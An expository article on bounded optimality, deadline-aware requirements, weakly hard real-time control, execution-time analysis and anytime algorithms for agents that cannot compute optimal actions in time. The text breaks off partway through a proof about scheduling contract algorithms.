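# Specifying acceptable behavior for agents that cannot compute optimal actions in time

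## Why "choose the best action" cannot be the requirement

In computer science, an agent is a system that takes in observations and acts on them, such as a chess program or a machine that reads addresses and sorts letters into bins. To tell whether an agent works, its builder needs a definition of acceptable behavior. The classical definition comes from decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty. It says that a perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, meaning the best average result given what the agent believes. The agent doesn't have to be omniscient, because the average is based on its own beliefs, but it must have found the best action by the time it acts. Computing that action takes time, and the situation may change before the agent finishes.

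For most tasks people would build an agent to do, no program can meet the requirement to choose the best action. Researchers in AI, control engineering and the theory of algorithms have therefore looked for requirements that a program can meet, such as answering by a deadline, reaching a minimum level of quality, or having a fallback plan that someone has checked in advance. The problems these alternatives must solve depend on exactly why the original requirement fails.

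### Behavior that a machine can produce

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian, 1995) provides the clearest vocabulary for this. In its model, at each time step the agent receives a percept, which is whatever it can observe at that moment, and performs an action. The environment consists of a set of states, a starting state, a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the action, and a rule that gives the agent's percept in each state.

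An *agent function* f maps the history of percepts up to time t to the action at time t. It describes the agent's behavior but not how the agent computes it. One possible action is the null action, which means doing nothing. An agent takes this action while it is still thinking.

An *agent program* is code that a machine M runs one time step at a time. In each step, M executes a finite number of instructions, updates the program's internal state and emits an action. If the program has not reached a decision within the step, the action is null or a repeat of the last one. Running program l on machine M therefore produces exactly one agent function, which Russell and Subramanian write as Agent(l, M). This function includes every delay, so the action at time t may be a response to percepts that arrived long before.

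The feasible set is then the set of behaviors that some program can produce on the machine:

Feasible(M) = { f : f = Agent(l, M) for some program l that runs on M }

Feasibility is much stricter than computability. A function is computable if some program eventually returns its value, but it is feasible only if a program on the given machine returns that value at the right moment. A machine with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any of 2^(2^26) different programs, a finite number with about twenty million digits. An agent with at least two actions has infinitely many possible agent functions, so almost all of them are infeasible on any given machine.

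In these terms perfect rationality is a condition on f. Let V(f, **E**) be the utility of the history of states that f brings about, averaged over the environments **E** that the designer has in mind. The perfectly rational agent function is

f_opt = argmax over all f of V(f, **E**)

This definition does not include the machine M, so it does not ensure that f_opt belongs to Feasible(M). Outside trivial environments, f_opt is usually not feasible, because the next percept arrives before M finishes the calculation.

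### The chess clock

Russell and Subramanian illustrate this with tournament chess, where each player has limited time and loses if it runs out. Suppose the machine is an ordinary personal computer, its opponents are human grandmasters, and its utility is the number of points it scores.

A program that picks the best move in a game is easy to write. It can use alpha-beta search, a standard method that explores lines of play and skips those that cannot affect the result. If the search follows every remaining line to the end of the game, it returns the minimax move, the one whose worst outcome is best. In a timed tournament, the program outputs only null actions while it searches for its first move. It keeps searching even after its time runs out, because the clock is one of the percepts it ignores. It therefore loses, and scores no better than a program that plays random legal moves.

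Russell and Subramanian call the property this program does have *calculative rationality*: the agent eventually returns what would have been the right choice when it began to deliberate. They estimate that this takes perhaps 10^50 times too long in chess. Much of classical AI aimed for calculative rationality, then tried to speed up the programs in the hope that their behavior would approach the ideal. The chess program gives reason to doubt that hope, because it follows the ideal rule exactly and still plays about as badly as possible.

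Russell and Subramanian claim, but do not prove, that no program on a personal computer can play optimal tournament chess. Aviezri Fraenkel, a mathematician who works on games, has pointed out that the usual reason for believing this, the large number of possible moves, is a poor one. Nim, a game of taking objects from heaps, can have more moves than chess, yet it has a very easy winning strategy. Counting moves therefore cannot rule out an undiscovered easy strategy for chess on the ordinary board. To get a theorem, one has to consider boards of increasing size.

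### How hard the best plan is to find

Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that chess on an n×n board is complete for exponential time. *Playing Games with Algorithms*, a survey of such results, defines the problem as determining who can force checkmate from an arbitrary position, with one king per side and numbers of other pieces that grow with the board.

"Complete" combines two statements, and *A Note on the Computational Complexity of Selfmate and Reflexmate Chess Problems* (2022) sketches the argument for each. The first is that brute force solves the problem in exponential time, because a board with n² squares has at most exponentially many arrangements of pieces. The second is that the problem is as hard as any that can be solved in exponential time. To prove this, Fraenkel and Lichtenstein started from a game already known to be that hard, in which two players take turns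 changing the value of one true-or-false variable. They built clusters of chess pieces that act like the variables, so that White has a forced win exactly when the first player of the variable game has one. A fast chess solver would therefore solve every problem in the class quickly. No such solver can exist, and this follows without any unproved assumption from the time hierarchy theorem of the 1960s, which shows that some problems in the class have no polynomial-time algorithm, that is, none whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the input size.

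Fraenkel and Lichtenstein's unconditional lower bound depends on leaving out the rule that lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. With that rule, games have polynomial length, the problem is in the complexity class PSPACE, and the lower bound no longer applies.

Planning when the agent cannot see everything that matters falls in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The standard model for this kind of planning is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A hidden state changes at random in a way that depends on the agent's actions. The agent gets noisy observations of the state and tries to collect as much reward as possible over a number of steps called the horizon. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) gives the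 example of deciding when to feed a baby, whose hunger the parent has to guess from fussiness and the time since the last feed. Dynamic programming finds the best plan in time of order K⁴ when the state is visible, where K bounds the number of states, actions and steps. But if the state is hidden, the best action can depend on the whole history, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the horizon.

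Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved the finite-horizon problem PSPACE-complete. The result again depends on the input convention, under which a horizon of 1,000 steps counts as 1,000 symbols of input. It rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only if PSPACE is larger than P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, which complexity theorists believe but have not proved. This assumption is not needed when the description of the problem is very compressed, and *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* reports cases in which finding the optimal policy provably takes more than polynomial time.

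Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that even if an agent can do unlimited computation beforehand and store the results, it most likely cannot carry out an optimal policy with polynomial memory and polynomial computation at the time of acting. Requiring only a nearly optimal policy does not help much. According to *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, for several versions of the problem, polynomial-time algorithms that guarantee a result within a constant factor, or a constant amount, of the best are unlikely to exist or do not exist.

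The problem is harder still with an infinite horizon, where no algorithm, however long it runs, can decide in general whether some policy achieves more than a given value. *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* shows this both for discounted rewards, where later rewards count for less, and for undiscounted ones. With discounting, a planner can still approximate the value to any desired accuracy by ignoring rewards after a late enough step. For example, if each step's reward lies between 0 and 1 and counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, everything after the first 100 steps adds less than 0.0003 to the total. Without discounting, approximating the value is undecidable too.

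Complexity results that depend on unproven conjectures need rechecking after 2026. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture that a standard logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reports that Anthropic's algorithm overtakes brute force only beyond 10^10000 variables. The results on chess and on general POMDPs do not depend on this hypothesis. However, Dobson and colleagues cite a narrower result, a lower bound for POMDPs with informative observations, that assumes the hypothesis and is therefore no longer supported. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, recounts that the Unique Games Conjecture, on which many results about the difficulty of approximation had depended, was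 proved during the year.

In November the same two companies published proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, where NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Zhang Jiaxin (2026) notes in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* that whether P equals NP remained open. NP lies between P and PSPACE, so a proof that P equals PSPACE would also have proved that P equals NP, which means nobody has shown that planning under partial observation is easy. A proof that P and PSPACE differ would only make its hardness unconditional.

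Results from 2026 changed what is known about the exceptions. Dobson and colleagues assume that one can guess the hidden state correctly from each observation with at least some fixed probability. Near-optimal planning then takes quasipolynomial time, roughly K raised to the power log K. For K = 1,000, that is about 10^30 steps instead of the 10^301 that exponential time would require, but still too many to choose a move before the clock runs out. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) proves that exact planning over a finite horizon stays PSPACE-hard even if each state has some chance of revealing itself. For an infinite horizon, *Decisiveness for Countable MDPs and Insights for NPLCSs and POMDPs* (Bertrand, Bouyer and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that approximates the best achievable probability of never entering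 a forbidden set of states. This is encouraging for requirements about avoiding bad states, because the question is tractable in principle while most numerical questions about POMDPs are undecidable.

These theorems all concern worst cases and how the required computation grows with problem size. A deadline is a stricter requirement, because a problem solvable in polynomial time can still take a minute when the agent has only a second.

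### What a standard can judge

Part of the trouble with "choose the best action" is that people have used it for several purposes at once. A *requirement* defines acceptable behavior. A *design* is a way of building the agent. *Verification* is the evidence that an agent of that design meets the requirement, whether a proof, a test or a measured running time. In the chess case, the requirement was to score as many points as possible, and the design was exhaustive alpha-beta search. The available proof shows that alpha-beta returns the minimax move, which verifies a different requirement that has no time limit.

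Good requirements leave the design open. In *Suboptimal Heuristic Search*, Ruml lists eight tasks for a planning algorithm, including finding the lowest-cost plan within a time limit and returning the next action within a time limit. None of the tasks specifies which algorithm to use. Keeping requirements separate from design matters more when an agent decides what to do as it runs. For such agents, Foster (2026) proposes developing a notion of "behavioral correctness" in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*.

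Computer scientists distinguish two kinds of requirements on behavior over time. A safety property forbids some bad event, such as the agent's clock running out before it moves, and a single finite run in which the event occurs proves a violation. A liveness property requires that some good event eventually happen, such as the search returning the best move. No finite run can prove a violation of a liveness property, because the event could still happen later. Calculative rationality is a liveness property, so a program can satisfy it and still lose every game by running out of time.

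A standard can also apply either to the outcome, meaning the action taken and its result, or to the reasoning behind a choice. Users care about outcomes, but one outcome is weak evidence, since a reckless move sometimes wins. For reasoning, the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1971 that a rational agent maximize expected utility, taking into account the time and other resources that deliberation uses. In chess with a time limit per move, such an agent would examine the positions that lead it to the best move it can reach before time runs out. But selecting those positions is itself a computation, often harder than choosing the move, and it uses some of the same limited time.

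Russell and Subramanian conclude that optimality should be required of the program as a whole. Designers control programs, and a program may direct its search with a rule that takes little computation and does badly in some positions but well over many games. They call the best program for a given machine bounded optimal. Judging programs instead of actions can change which behavior meets the requirement, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma played for a fixed number of rounds. If two players have unlimited computing power, the only equilibrium is for them to betray each other throughout. If each must instead submit a finite automaton, a simple program whose number of internal states is less than exponential in the number of rounds, an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists.

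Herbert Simon, the economist and AI pioneer, drew a related distinction in the 1970s. Behavior is *substantively* rational if it suits the agent's goals in the circumstances, however the agent arrived at it. It is *procedurally* rational if it results from appropriate deliberation. The exhaustive chess program is procedurally rational if "appropriate" deliberation only has to be logically sound, but not if it also has to finish in time. Simon worked mostly on agents that stop at a good enough answer, and Russell and Subramanian complain that this work produced no general theory of how to design agents.

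This argument rests on an old principle in ethics, usually credited to Kant, that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. For agents, the feasible set gives "can" a precise meaning. A requirement that every program on the machine violates is useless for choosing between programs. A strong chess engine and the exhaustive searcher both fail it, so it gives no reason to prefer the engine.

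An unattainable ideal can still be useful, since designers can try to get close to it, but "close" then needs its own definition, and that definition becomes the actual requirement. Similarity of method is clearly the wrong definition, as the chess program shows. Russell and Subramanian also suspect that calculatively rational designs are poor starting points for building good bounded agents, though they concede that this is unproven. In 1987, Hector Levesque and Ronald Brachman suggested keeping the ideal and restricting the agent to environments simple enough to make it feasible. This works where the builder chooses the environment, but a chess player has to accept the time limit.

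The principle also has a loophole, because what an agent "can" do depends on its machine. A builder could excuse an agent's bad behavior by running it on a slow machine, so the builder must also meet a requirement when choosing the machine.

### Three procedures and one deadline

Criteria that sound alike in the abstract can disagree about a particular agent, and a small example of Russell and Subramanian's is enough to bring this out. An agent has three procedures for choosing an action:

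| Procedure | Quality | Run time |
|---|---|---|
| r1 | 0.2 | 2 s |
| r2 | 0.5 | 5 s |
| r3 | 0.7 | 7 s |

Quality is the expected reward from the action the procedure recommends, provided the agent acts by the deadline. The reward does not shrink before the deadline, but an answer is worth nothing after it. A procedure that is still running at the deadline gives no answer.

The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment between 0 and 10 seconds, so the chance that it has arrived by time t is t/10. The designer knows this distribution, the qualities and the run times. Nobody knows the actual deadline until a signal announces it, and the agent then acts at once on the best answer it has finished. If it has finished none, it earns 0. Russell and Subramanian's mail sorter faces a similar problem, because it has to send each letter to a bin before the next letter arrives.

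An agent program here is a fixed list of one or more procedures, which the machine runs in order, each on the same initial input. If the machine finishes the list before the deadline, the agent immediately acts on its best answer. All three procedures together take 14 seconds, so no agent can finish a list that contains them all.

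## Writing deadlines into the requirement

The exhaustive chess program loses because a move has no value once the player's time has run out. A deadline specifies how the value of an action depends on when the agent takes it. Russell and Subramanian compare a deadline with a starter's pistol. Both mark a single moment, but they differ in the utility function, which penalizes a runner for moving before the pistol and a chess player for moving after time runs out. A designer who specifies only the value of each move has therefore left out the deadline, even if the model of the environment includes a clock.

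### Three ways that value can depend on time

Russell and Subramanian define three forms of time dependence. Let q be the value of an action taken immediately and t the time when the agent takes it. Doing nothing has value 0.

With a *fixed deadline* at a known time d, the action keeps its full value until d and has no effect afterwards:

value = q if t ≤ d, and 0 if t > d

With a *fixed time cost* c, every second of delay costs the same amount, as when a taxi is waiting outside or a lawyer charges by the hour:

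value = q − c × t

Russell and Subramanian concede that no real environment has exactly this form, because utility has a finite range and so the cost cannot accumulate forever. The form is a good approximation for short delays and small costs.

With a *stochastic deadline*, the agent knows only how likely the deadline is to fall at each moment. The value of acting at time t is then an average over the possible deadlines:

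expected value = q × (probability that the deadline has not passed by time t)

The form matters a great deal to which procedure is best. Here is what each of the three procedures from the earlier example earns if the agent runs it alone and acts as soon as it finishes:

| Time dependence | r1 (0.2, 2 s) | r2 (0.5, 5 s) | r3 (0.7, 7 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed deadline at 6 s | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 |
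| Fixed deadline at 8 s | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Cost of 0.05 per second | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Deadline equally likely at any moment from 0 to 10 s | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

If each second subtracts 0.1 from the payoff, all three procedures yield exactly 0, and at any higher rate the agent does better not to think.

A stochastic deadline may come with a warning signal, as in the three-procedure example. Russell and Subramanian call this signal a herald. Suppose the agent runs r1 and then r2, finishing them at 2 and 7 seconds. With a herald, it earns 0.2 from r1 if the deadline falls between those times (probability 0.5) and 0.5 from r2 if the deadline falls later (probability 0.3), for an average of 0.25. Without a herald, the agent acts only when it reaches the end of its list at 7 seconds, so it earns nothing if the deadline comes sooner, and its average drops to 0.15. Russell and Subramanian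 leave this case out of their analysis, describing the agent as "walking blindfolded towards the utility cliff", like a researcher who keeps improving a paper and risks being scooped.

### Hard, firm, soft and weakly hard deadlines

Engineers who build real-time systems, such as car brakes and flight controls, classify deadlines by the consequences of missing them. Their basic unit is the *task*, a computation that runs repeatedly, with a deadline for each run.

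A deadline is *hard* if any miss counts as a system failure. Lipari and Palopoli (2015), in *Real-Time scheduling*, give the example of electronic brakes, which must respond within a maximum delay after the driver presses the pedal. A deadline is *firm* if a late answer is useless but does no damage, which matches the fixed-deadline formula above. A deadline is *soft* if a late answer only lowers the quality of the service. For example, a video player showing 40 frames per second has 25 milliseconds to decode each frame, and if it is late, the viewer briefly sees blocks of wrong pixels. Designers of soft systems may limit the number of misses, their probability, or the *tardiness*, which is the longest time by which an answer can miss its deadline.

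*Weakly hard real-time systems* (Bernat, Burns and Llamosi, 2001) argues that most systems classified as hard can tolerate some missed deadlines if the misses follow a known and predictable pattern. Under a *weakly hard* deadline, at most m of any K consecutive runs may be late. This differs from a limit on the average because it also restricts how closely misses can cluster. If 20% of runs may be late on average, a hundred late runs in a row are acceptable as long as four hundred punctual ones follow. If at most 2 of any 10 consecutive runs may be late, there can never be more than two late runs in a row, and a designer can add a second limit that rules out even two.

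The agent in the three-procedure example cannot meet a hard deadline, because with probability 0.2 the deadline falls within the first two seconds, before r1 has finished. A weakly hard deadline doesn't help if the agent faces a long series of such problems with independent deadlines, because it will eventually miss K in a row, whatever K is. This agent can meet only a requirement about averages or probabilities.

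### Why research concentrates on hard deadlines

Most research on real-time systems assumes hard deadlines, although many systems can tolerate a late answer. Lipari and Palopoli attribute this assumption to *separation of concerns*, because hard deadlines let an engineer check the timing without knowing what the system is for.

Suppose three independent tasks share one processor. The first needs at most 1 unit of computing time in every 4, the second 2 in every 5, and the third 2 in every 6. Each run must finish before the next run of the same task begins. The processor always works on the task with the nearest deadline, a rule called earliest deadline first. The tasks will then meet all their deadlines if and only if the total load is at most 1. Here the load is 1/4 + 2/5 + 2/6, or about 0.983, so the tasks meet their deadlines. The check uses only the three computing times and three periods,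 so it works equally well for tasks that control brakes and tasks that process video.

Hard deadlines also simplify the design of controllers, because a control engineer can compensate for a constant delay. The system can keep the delay constant by holding each result until its deadline, even when the computation finishes early.

The check is reliable only if the numbers that go into it are accurate. Lipari and Palopoli show that if the first task takes 2 units instead of 1 in its first three runs, all three tasks miss deadlines, including the two that kept to their limits. One remedy is to give each task a budget of computing time and keep it from using time reserved for the others, so that only the task that overruns is late. Linux has included a scheduler that does this since version 3.14.

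A larger problem is that reserving enough time for a task's longest possible run leaves the processor idle almost all the time. On modern processors, that run may take orders of magnitude longer than the average one, and it happens very rarely. This waste is the main reason to work out how many missed deadlines a system can tolerate.

### How many misses a controller can survive

Consider a controller that tries to bring some quantity to zero, such as a drone's distance from its intended position. Suppose the quantity is multiplied by 0.5 in each period in which the controller answers in time, and by 1.2 in each period in which it does not. After one answer and three misses the quantity has changed by a factor of

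0.5 × 1.2³ = 0.864

so it has still shrunk. After one answer and four misses the factor is

0.5 × 1.2⁴ = 1.037

and it has grown. The controller is therefore stable, meaning that the quantity goes to zero in the long run, if at most 3 of any 4 deadlines are missed. It may be unstable if 4 of any 5 can be. The exact dividing line is a miss rate of about 79%.

A drone can be stable in this sense and still be lost in the short term. A limit of 75 misses in any 100 runs has the same ratio as 3 in 4, but it allows all 75 misses to come in a row. The quantity would then grow to about 870,000 times its starting value before 25 answers brought it down to 0.026 times its starting value.

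Random misses call for more caution too. Lipari and Palopoli use a criterion under which the average *square* of the quantity must go to zero. If each deadline is missed independently with probability μ, this requires

(1 − μ) × 0.5² + μ × 1.2² < 1

which holds only for μ below about 63%. At a miss rate of 75% the quantity still goes to zero with probability 1, but its average square grows by 14% per period, because rare long runs of misses produce enormous values.

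Real controllers deal with several quantities at once, such as position, speed and the controller's own memory. The two multipliers then become two matrices, one for a period with an answer and one for a period without. The order of answers and misses now matters, because multiplying matrices in a different order gives a different result. The *joint spectral radius* handles this by taking the worst order:

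ρ = limit, as k grows, of the largest value of ‖A_k ⋯ A_2 A_1‖^(1/k) over all sequences of k matrices from the set

The bars stand for a norm, which measures how much a matrix can enlarge a state. The joint spectral radius is the fastest possible long-run growth per period, and if it is below 1, the system is stable under every order. For the drone it is 1.2, since the sequence could consist entirely of misses. The *constrained* joint spectral radius, which covers only the sequences that the deadline allows, is 0.964 for at most 3 misses in 4 and 1.007 for at most 4 in 5.

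Computing this number is difficult for large systems, so Gaukler, Rheinfels and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence Rate Abstractions for Weakly-Hard Real-Time Control*, look for a simpler test. They summarize the whole state by one number that bounds its size, and find a factor r₀ that limits the bound's growth in a period with an answer and a larger factor r₁ for a period without one. With at most m misses in any K periods, they prove that the system is stable if

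r₀^((K−m)/K) × r₁^(m/K) < 1

This applies the drone calculation to a bound. The result depends only on the ratio of m to K, so it is the same for 1 miss in 2 as for 2 misses in 4.

Gaukler and colleagues show with a counterexample that this distinction can determine whether a system is stable. In their system of three quantities, a miss halves the first quantity and puts 1,000 times its old value into the second. An answer in the next period erases the second quantity, so the large value does no harm. But a second miss in a row moves the large value into the third quantity, and the next answer adds half of it back to the first. The system is stable with at most 1 miss in any 2 periods. If 2 misses are allowed in any 4 periods, repeating two answers followed by two misses can multiply the state by more than 250 every four periods. A system that passes the test is therefore stable, but some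 stable systems fail it.

*Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints* (Vreman, Pazzaglia and colleagues, 2021) proves that if a system is stable under one limit on missed deadlines, it is also stable under any stricter limit. The stricter limit allows only some of the sequences of met and missed deadlines that the looser one allows, so its worst case cannot be worse. An engineer can therefore prove stability once for a loose limit and let whoever schedules the processor choose a stricter one.

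Their results also show that a limit on misses is incomplete until the designer decides what happens to a late computation. They analyzed a standard industrial controller that runs every half second. With at most 1 miss in any 3 periods, it was stable whether the system stopped late computations or let them continue into the next period, and whether the system held the controller's last output or set it to zero. With at most 1 miss in any 2 periods, they could prove stability only when late computations continued. When the system stopped them, the joint spectral radius was between 0.960 and 1.070 with the output set to zero, and between 0.926 and 1.029 with the output held. Stability requires a value below 1, so these bounds don't settle whether the controller is stable in either case.

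A stable drone could still hit a wall, so the designer also needs a safety envelope, a set of states that the system must never leave. *SAW* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2020) presents a program that divides the envelope into small cells and calculates which cells the system could reach from each one after an answer and after a miss. The program follows every permitted pattern of K periods and discards the cells from which the system could leave the envelope, then keeps discarding cells that lead to discarded ones. A system that starts in one of the remaining cells stays in the envelope forever.

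The program verified the intended starting states in all six test problems, while an earlier method that reduced the state to one number verified none. The six problems had only one or two variables, and the slowest took about 12.5 minutes. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables, so the method is unlikely to scale to a complex robot.

### How long a computation can take

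A limit on missed deadlines is useful only if someone can show that the system respects it, which requires knowing how long its computations take. The traditional measure is the *worst-case execution time*, an upper bound on how long a piece of code can take on given hardware. Yano and Azumi (2026) write in *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* that, on modern processors, a single bound covering every case is too pessimistic to design around. They add that the practical substitute, measuring many runs and adding a margin to the longest, can fall below the true worst case.

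The *probabilistic* worst-case execution time replaces the single bound with a curve. For each time limit, the curve gives an upper bound on the probability that a run takes longer. The designer can choose a limit that matches the failure rate the application tolerates. For example, if a controller runs ten times a second and exceeds its limit with probability at most one in a million, it will be late on average at most about once every 28 hours.

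A weakly hard deadline depends on whether late runs come one at a time or in clusters, which that figure does not show. In a self-driving car, the workload rises with the number of objects in view, so one crowded street can slow many runs in a row. Yano and Azumi argue that treating this workload as random misrepresents it, because it is largely fixed once the scene is known. They want a model in which execution time is an explicit function of the scene and only the remaining variation is random, but no such model exists yet.

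Many neural networks do the same arithmetic on every input, but other programs on the same hardware can still slow them down. Swami (2026), in *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices*, tested an image-recognition network on a small computer, assuming that a medical device needs an answer every 100 milliseconds. On the main processor, the network took 14.5 milliseconds on average when nothing else was running. When other programs competed for the processor, memory and disk, the average rose to 104 milliseconds, and the slowest 1% of runs took at least 165 milliseconds. The outputs did not change, so an accuracy test would not have detected the delays.

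Even a fivefold safety margin would not have helped, because 99% of runs on the idle machine finished within 18.6 milliseconds, and five times that is only 93 milliseconds.

The same network stayed below 11 milliseconds on the computer's graphics processor (GPU), whatever else was running. The two versions used different software and numerical precision, so Swami cannot attribute the difference to the separate hardware alone. Moving to a GPU also does not solve the problem in general, because several networks may share it. *PairSight* (2026) examines 730,000 cases of paired computations on a data-center GPU, drawn from six models. How much one computation slows down depends on how both use the shared cache and memory, so timing a network by itself does not show how long it will take when it shares the GPU. *PairSight* can predict the slowdown from measurements of each computation in isolation,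 but its predictions are not upper bounds.

Safety measures can add to the computing load. *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (Martín, Flich and Hernández, 2026) notes that an ISO/IEC technical report proposes running several different networks and combining their outputs by vote, to avoid relying on any single network. If the networks share a GPU, running them all may make late answers more likely.

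### Six timing requirements for a self-driving car

A self-driving car combines all of these difficulties. Yano and Azumi, whose paper appeared in July 2026, surveyed research on the timing of such cars, with most attention to Autoware, an open-source driving system. They conclude that a car must meet six timing requirements at once:

| Requirement | What must hold |
|---|---|
| End-to-end latency | The total delay from sensor to steering and brakes stays within a limit |
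| Response time | Each computation finishes by its own deadline |
| Freshness and disparity | Sensor data are recent, and data that the car combines come from nearly the same moment |
| Probabilistic timing | The chance of an overrun is no higher than the safety goal tolerates |
| Guaranteed fail-safe | The emergency stop gets its computing time even while other functions are failing |
| Early detection | The car recognizes a coming miss while the computation is still running |

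Meeting every individual deadline does not ensure an acceptable total delay. In the version of Autoware that Yano and Azumi describe, a timer starts object tracking every 100 milliseconds and another starts the control program every 30. Data that just miss both timers wait up to 130 milliseconds, in addition to computing time. At 50 kilometers per hour, a car travels 1.8 meters in 130 milliseconds.

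Researchers have methods for each of the six requirements, but no analysis covers all of them for the same car. Yano and Azumi trace this to five gaps between theory and practice:

- **Unit:** Classical theory gives a deadline to the same piece of code that the scheduler runs. In a car, the scheduler runs small functions, while the safety limits apply to long chains of them.
- **Measures:** The theory mostly checks deadlines, but the age of the data and the time differences between sensors matter as well.
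- **Hardware:** Most models include only the main processor and leave out GPUs, memory and communication.
- **Variation:** The theory assumes that execution times vary little, whereas in traffic they vary widely.
- **Safety:** The theory treats safety as a separate matter to settle afterwards, whereas a car has to detect a dangerous delay and respond to it while driving.

The software is partly at fault, because timing models assume that a program sends its results when it finishes, but ROS 2, the robotics framework that Autoware uses, lets a program send them at any point. The analysis is therefore valid only if every programmer writes programs that send results only at the end, and nothing enforces this.

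Yano and Azumi consider absolute guarantees impractical for the driving functions, so they accept that these will occasionally be late. They apply the strictest guarantee to the emergency stop, the car's fallback plan, which must work when the rest of the system is overloaded. Deciding when to trigger it is an unsolved problem. If the car waits too long, it will not have time to stop safely, and if it reacts too early, it will make emergency stops for computations that would have finished in time.

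## What an interrupted computation can promise

If a program produces nothing until it finishes, stopping it early wastes all its work. The self-driving car that must choose between an emergency stop and a late answer faces this problem. Many programs avoid it by finding a rough answer quickly and then improving it. Thomas Dean named these *anytime algorithms* in the late 1980s, in work with Mark Boddy on planning under time pressure, and Eric Horvitz studied similar methods for reasoning with limited resources.

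A program that sums a series is a simple example, because each term brings the result closer to the true value. *Real-Time Robot Deliberation by Compilation and Monitoring of Anytime Algorithms* (Zilberstein, 1994) distinguishes this kind of improvement, in accuracy, from improvements in certainty, which is how likely the answer is to be right, and specificity, which is how much detail it contains. Whatever the measure, the algorithm's *performance profile* Q(t) gives the quality of its answer after t seconds of computing.

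In 1991, Stuart Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein divided anytime algorithms into two classes. An *interruptible* algorithm can stop without warning and still return an answer. Hill climbing is interruptible because it always holds a complete solution, which it improves through small changes. A *contract* algorithm must receive its time allowance at the start and may return nothing if it stops early. For example, a route planner might divide a map into squares, using smaller ones when it has more time. Smaller squares give better routes, but the planner has no route until it finishes searching the grid it chose.

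The agent with three procedures becomes a contract algorithm if it learns the deadline at the start. It runs the best procedure that can finish by the deadline, so its performance profile starts at 0 and jumps each time the time allowed reaches another procedure's run time.

### What a requirement can demand

The weakest useful requirement is that the agent have some answer at every moment. A designer can meet it by storing a default action, such as staying in the same lane.

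Another possible requirement is that the quality of the answer never falls as computing time grows. This is easy to meet if the program can measure the quality of its own answers, because it can keep the best one so far, called the incumbent, and replace it only with a better one. A route planner can measure a route by adding up the lengths of its segments. A program that diagnoses illnesses usually can't measure the quality of its answers, because it has no way to check which of its diagnoses is right.

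More computation can make an answer worse even in a well-understood algorithm. Beam search builds plans one step at a time and keeps only a fixed number of partial plans, the beam width, at each step. Lemons, Ruml and colleagues note in *Triangle Search* that a wider beam sometimes returns a worse plan, because the extra partial plans can have promising-looking continuations that push out the one that would have led to the better result. An earlier algorithm of theirs prevents this by filling the places in the beam in a fixed order, so that later places cannot affect earlier ones.

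A third possibility is to require a certain profile on average. Zilberstein uses *conditional* performance profiles, which give the expected output quality for each computing time and input quality. In a simulated robot, for instance, the quality of the planned path depended on both the planning time and how reliably the vision program had identified obstacles. But an average doesn't show how often an algorithm fails. One that returns a perfect answer 80% of the time and a useless one otherwise has the same average as one that always scores 0.8, so Zilberstein also uses profiles that give the probability of each level of quality.

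The strongest requirement is a worst-case profile, which must hold for every input. Meeting it takes a proof about the algorithm and a bound on how long the code takes to run on the machine. Every contract algorithm allows a weaker worst-case guarantee, which compares an interruptible algorithm with the contract algorithm inside it.

### Why a machine four times as fast is enough

A simple schedule turns any contract algorithm into an interruptible one. The machine runs the algorithm with a time limit of 1 second, then restarts it with limits of 2 seconds, 4 seconds, 8 seconds and so on. When someone interrupts it, it returns the answer from the last run it finished. Russell and Zilberstein showed that the time limit for that run is always more than a quarter of the total elapsed time.

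The proof takes a few lines. The contract of length 2^k finishes at time

1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 2^k = 2^(k+1) − 1

and the next contract finishes at 2^(k+2) − 1. Suppose the interruption comes at a time t between these two moments. Then

t ≤ 2^(k+2) − 1 < 4 × 2^k

so the last finished contract, which has length 2^k, is longer than t/4. The worst time to interrupt is just before a contract finishes. At just under 15 seconds, the best available answer comes from the 4-second contract, and at just under 1,023 seconds it comes from the 256-second contract.

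If the contract algorithm has profile Q, and more time never makes its answers worse, the interruptible version returns an answer of quality at least Q(t/4) when interrupted at time t. On a machine four times as fast, it returns at least Q(t), the quality the contract algorithm would reach on the original machine if given the deadline at the start. The guarantee holds only after the first contract has finished.

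No other schedule can improve on the factor of four. Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing (1999), in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms*, studied how best to sequence contracts, and they proved this lower bound for a single processor. Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues (2002), in *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors*, give a more general proof, which is short in the case of one processor. Assume each contract is longer than the one before, since a shorter one would be wasted. Let S_k be the total length of the first k contracts, and let r be the schedule's worst ratio of elapsed time to the length of the longest finished contract. Just before contract k+1 finishes, the elapsed time is S_(k+1), and the longest finished contract has length S_k − S_(k−1). Therefore

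S_(k+1) ≤ r × (S_k − S_(k−1))

Let p_k = S_k / S_(k−1), the factor by which contract k increases the total. Dividing both sides by S_k gives

p_(k+1) ≤ r × (1 − 1/p_k)

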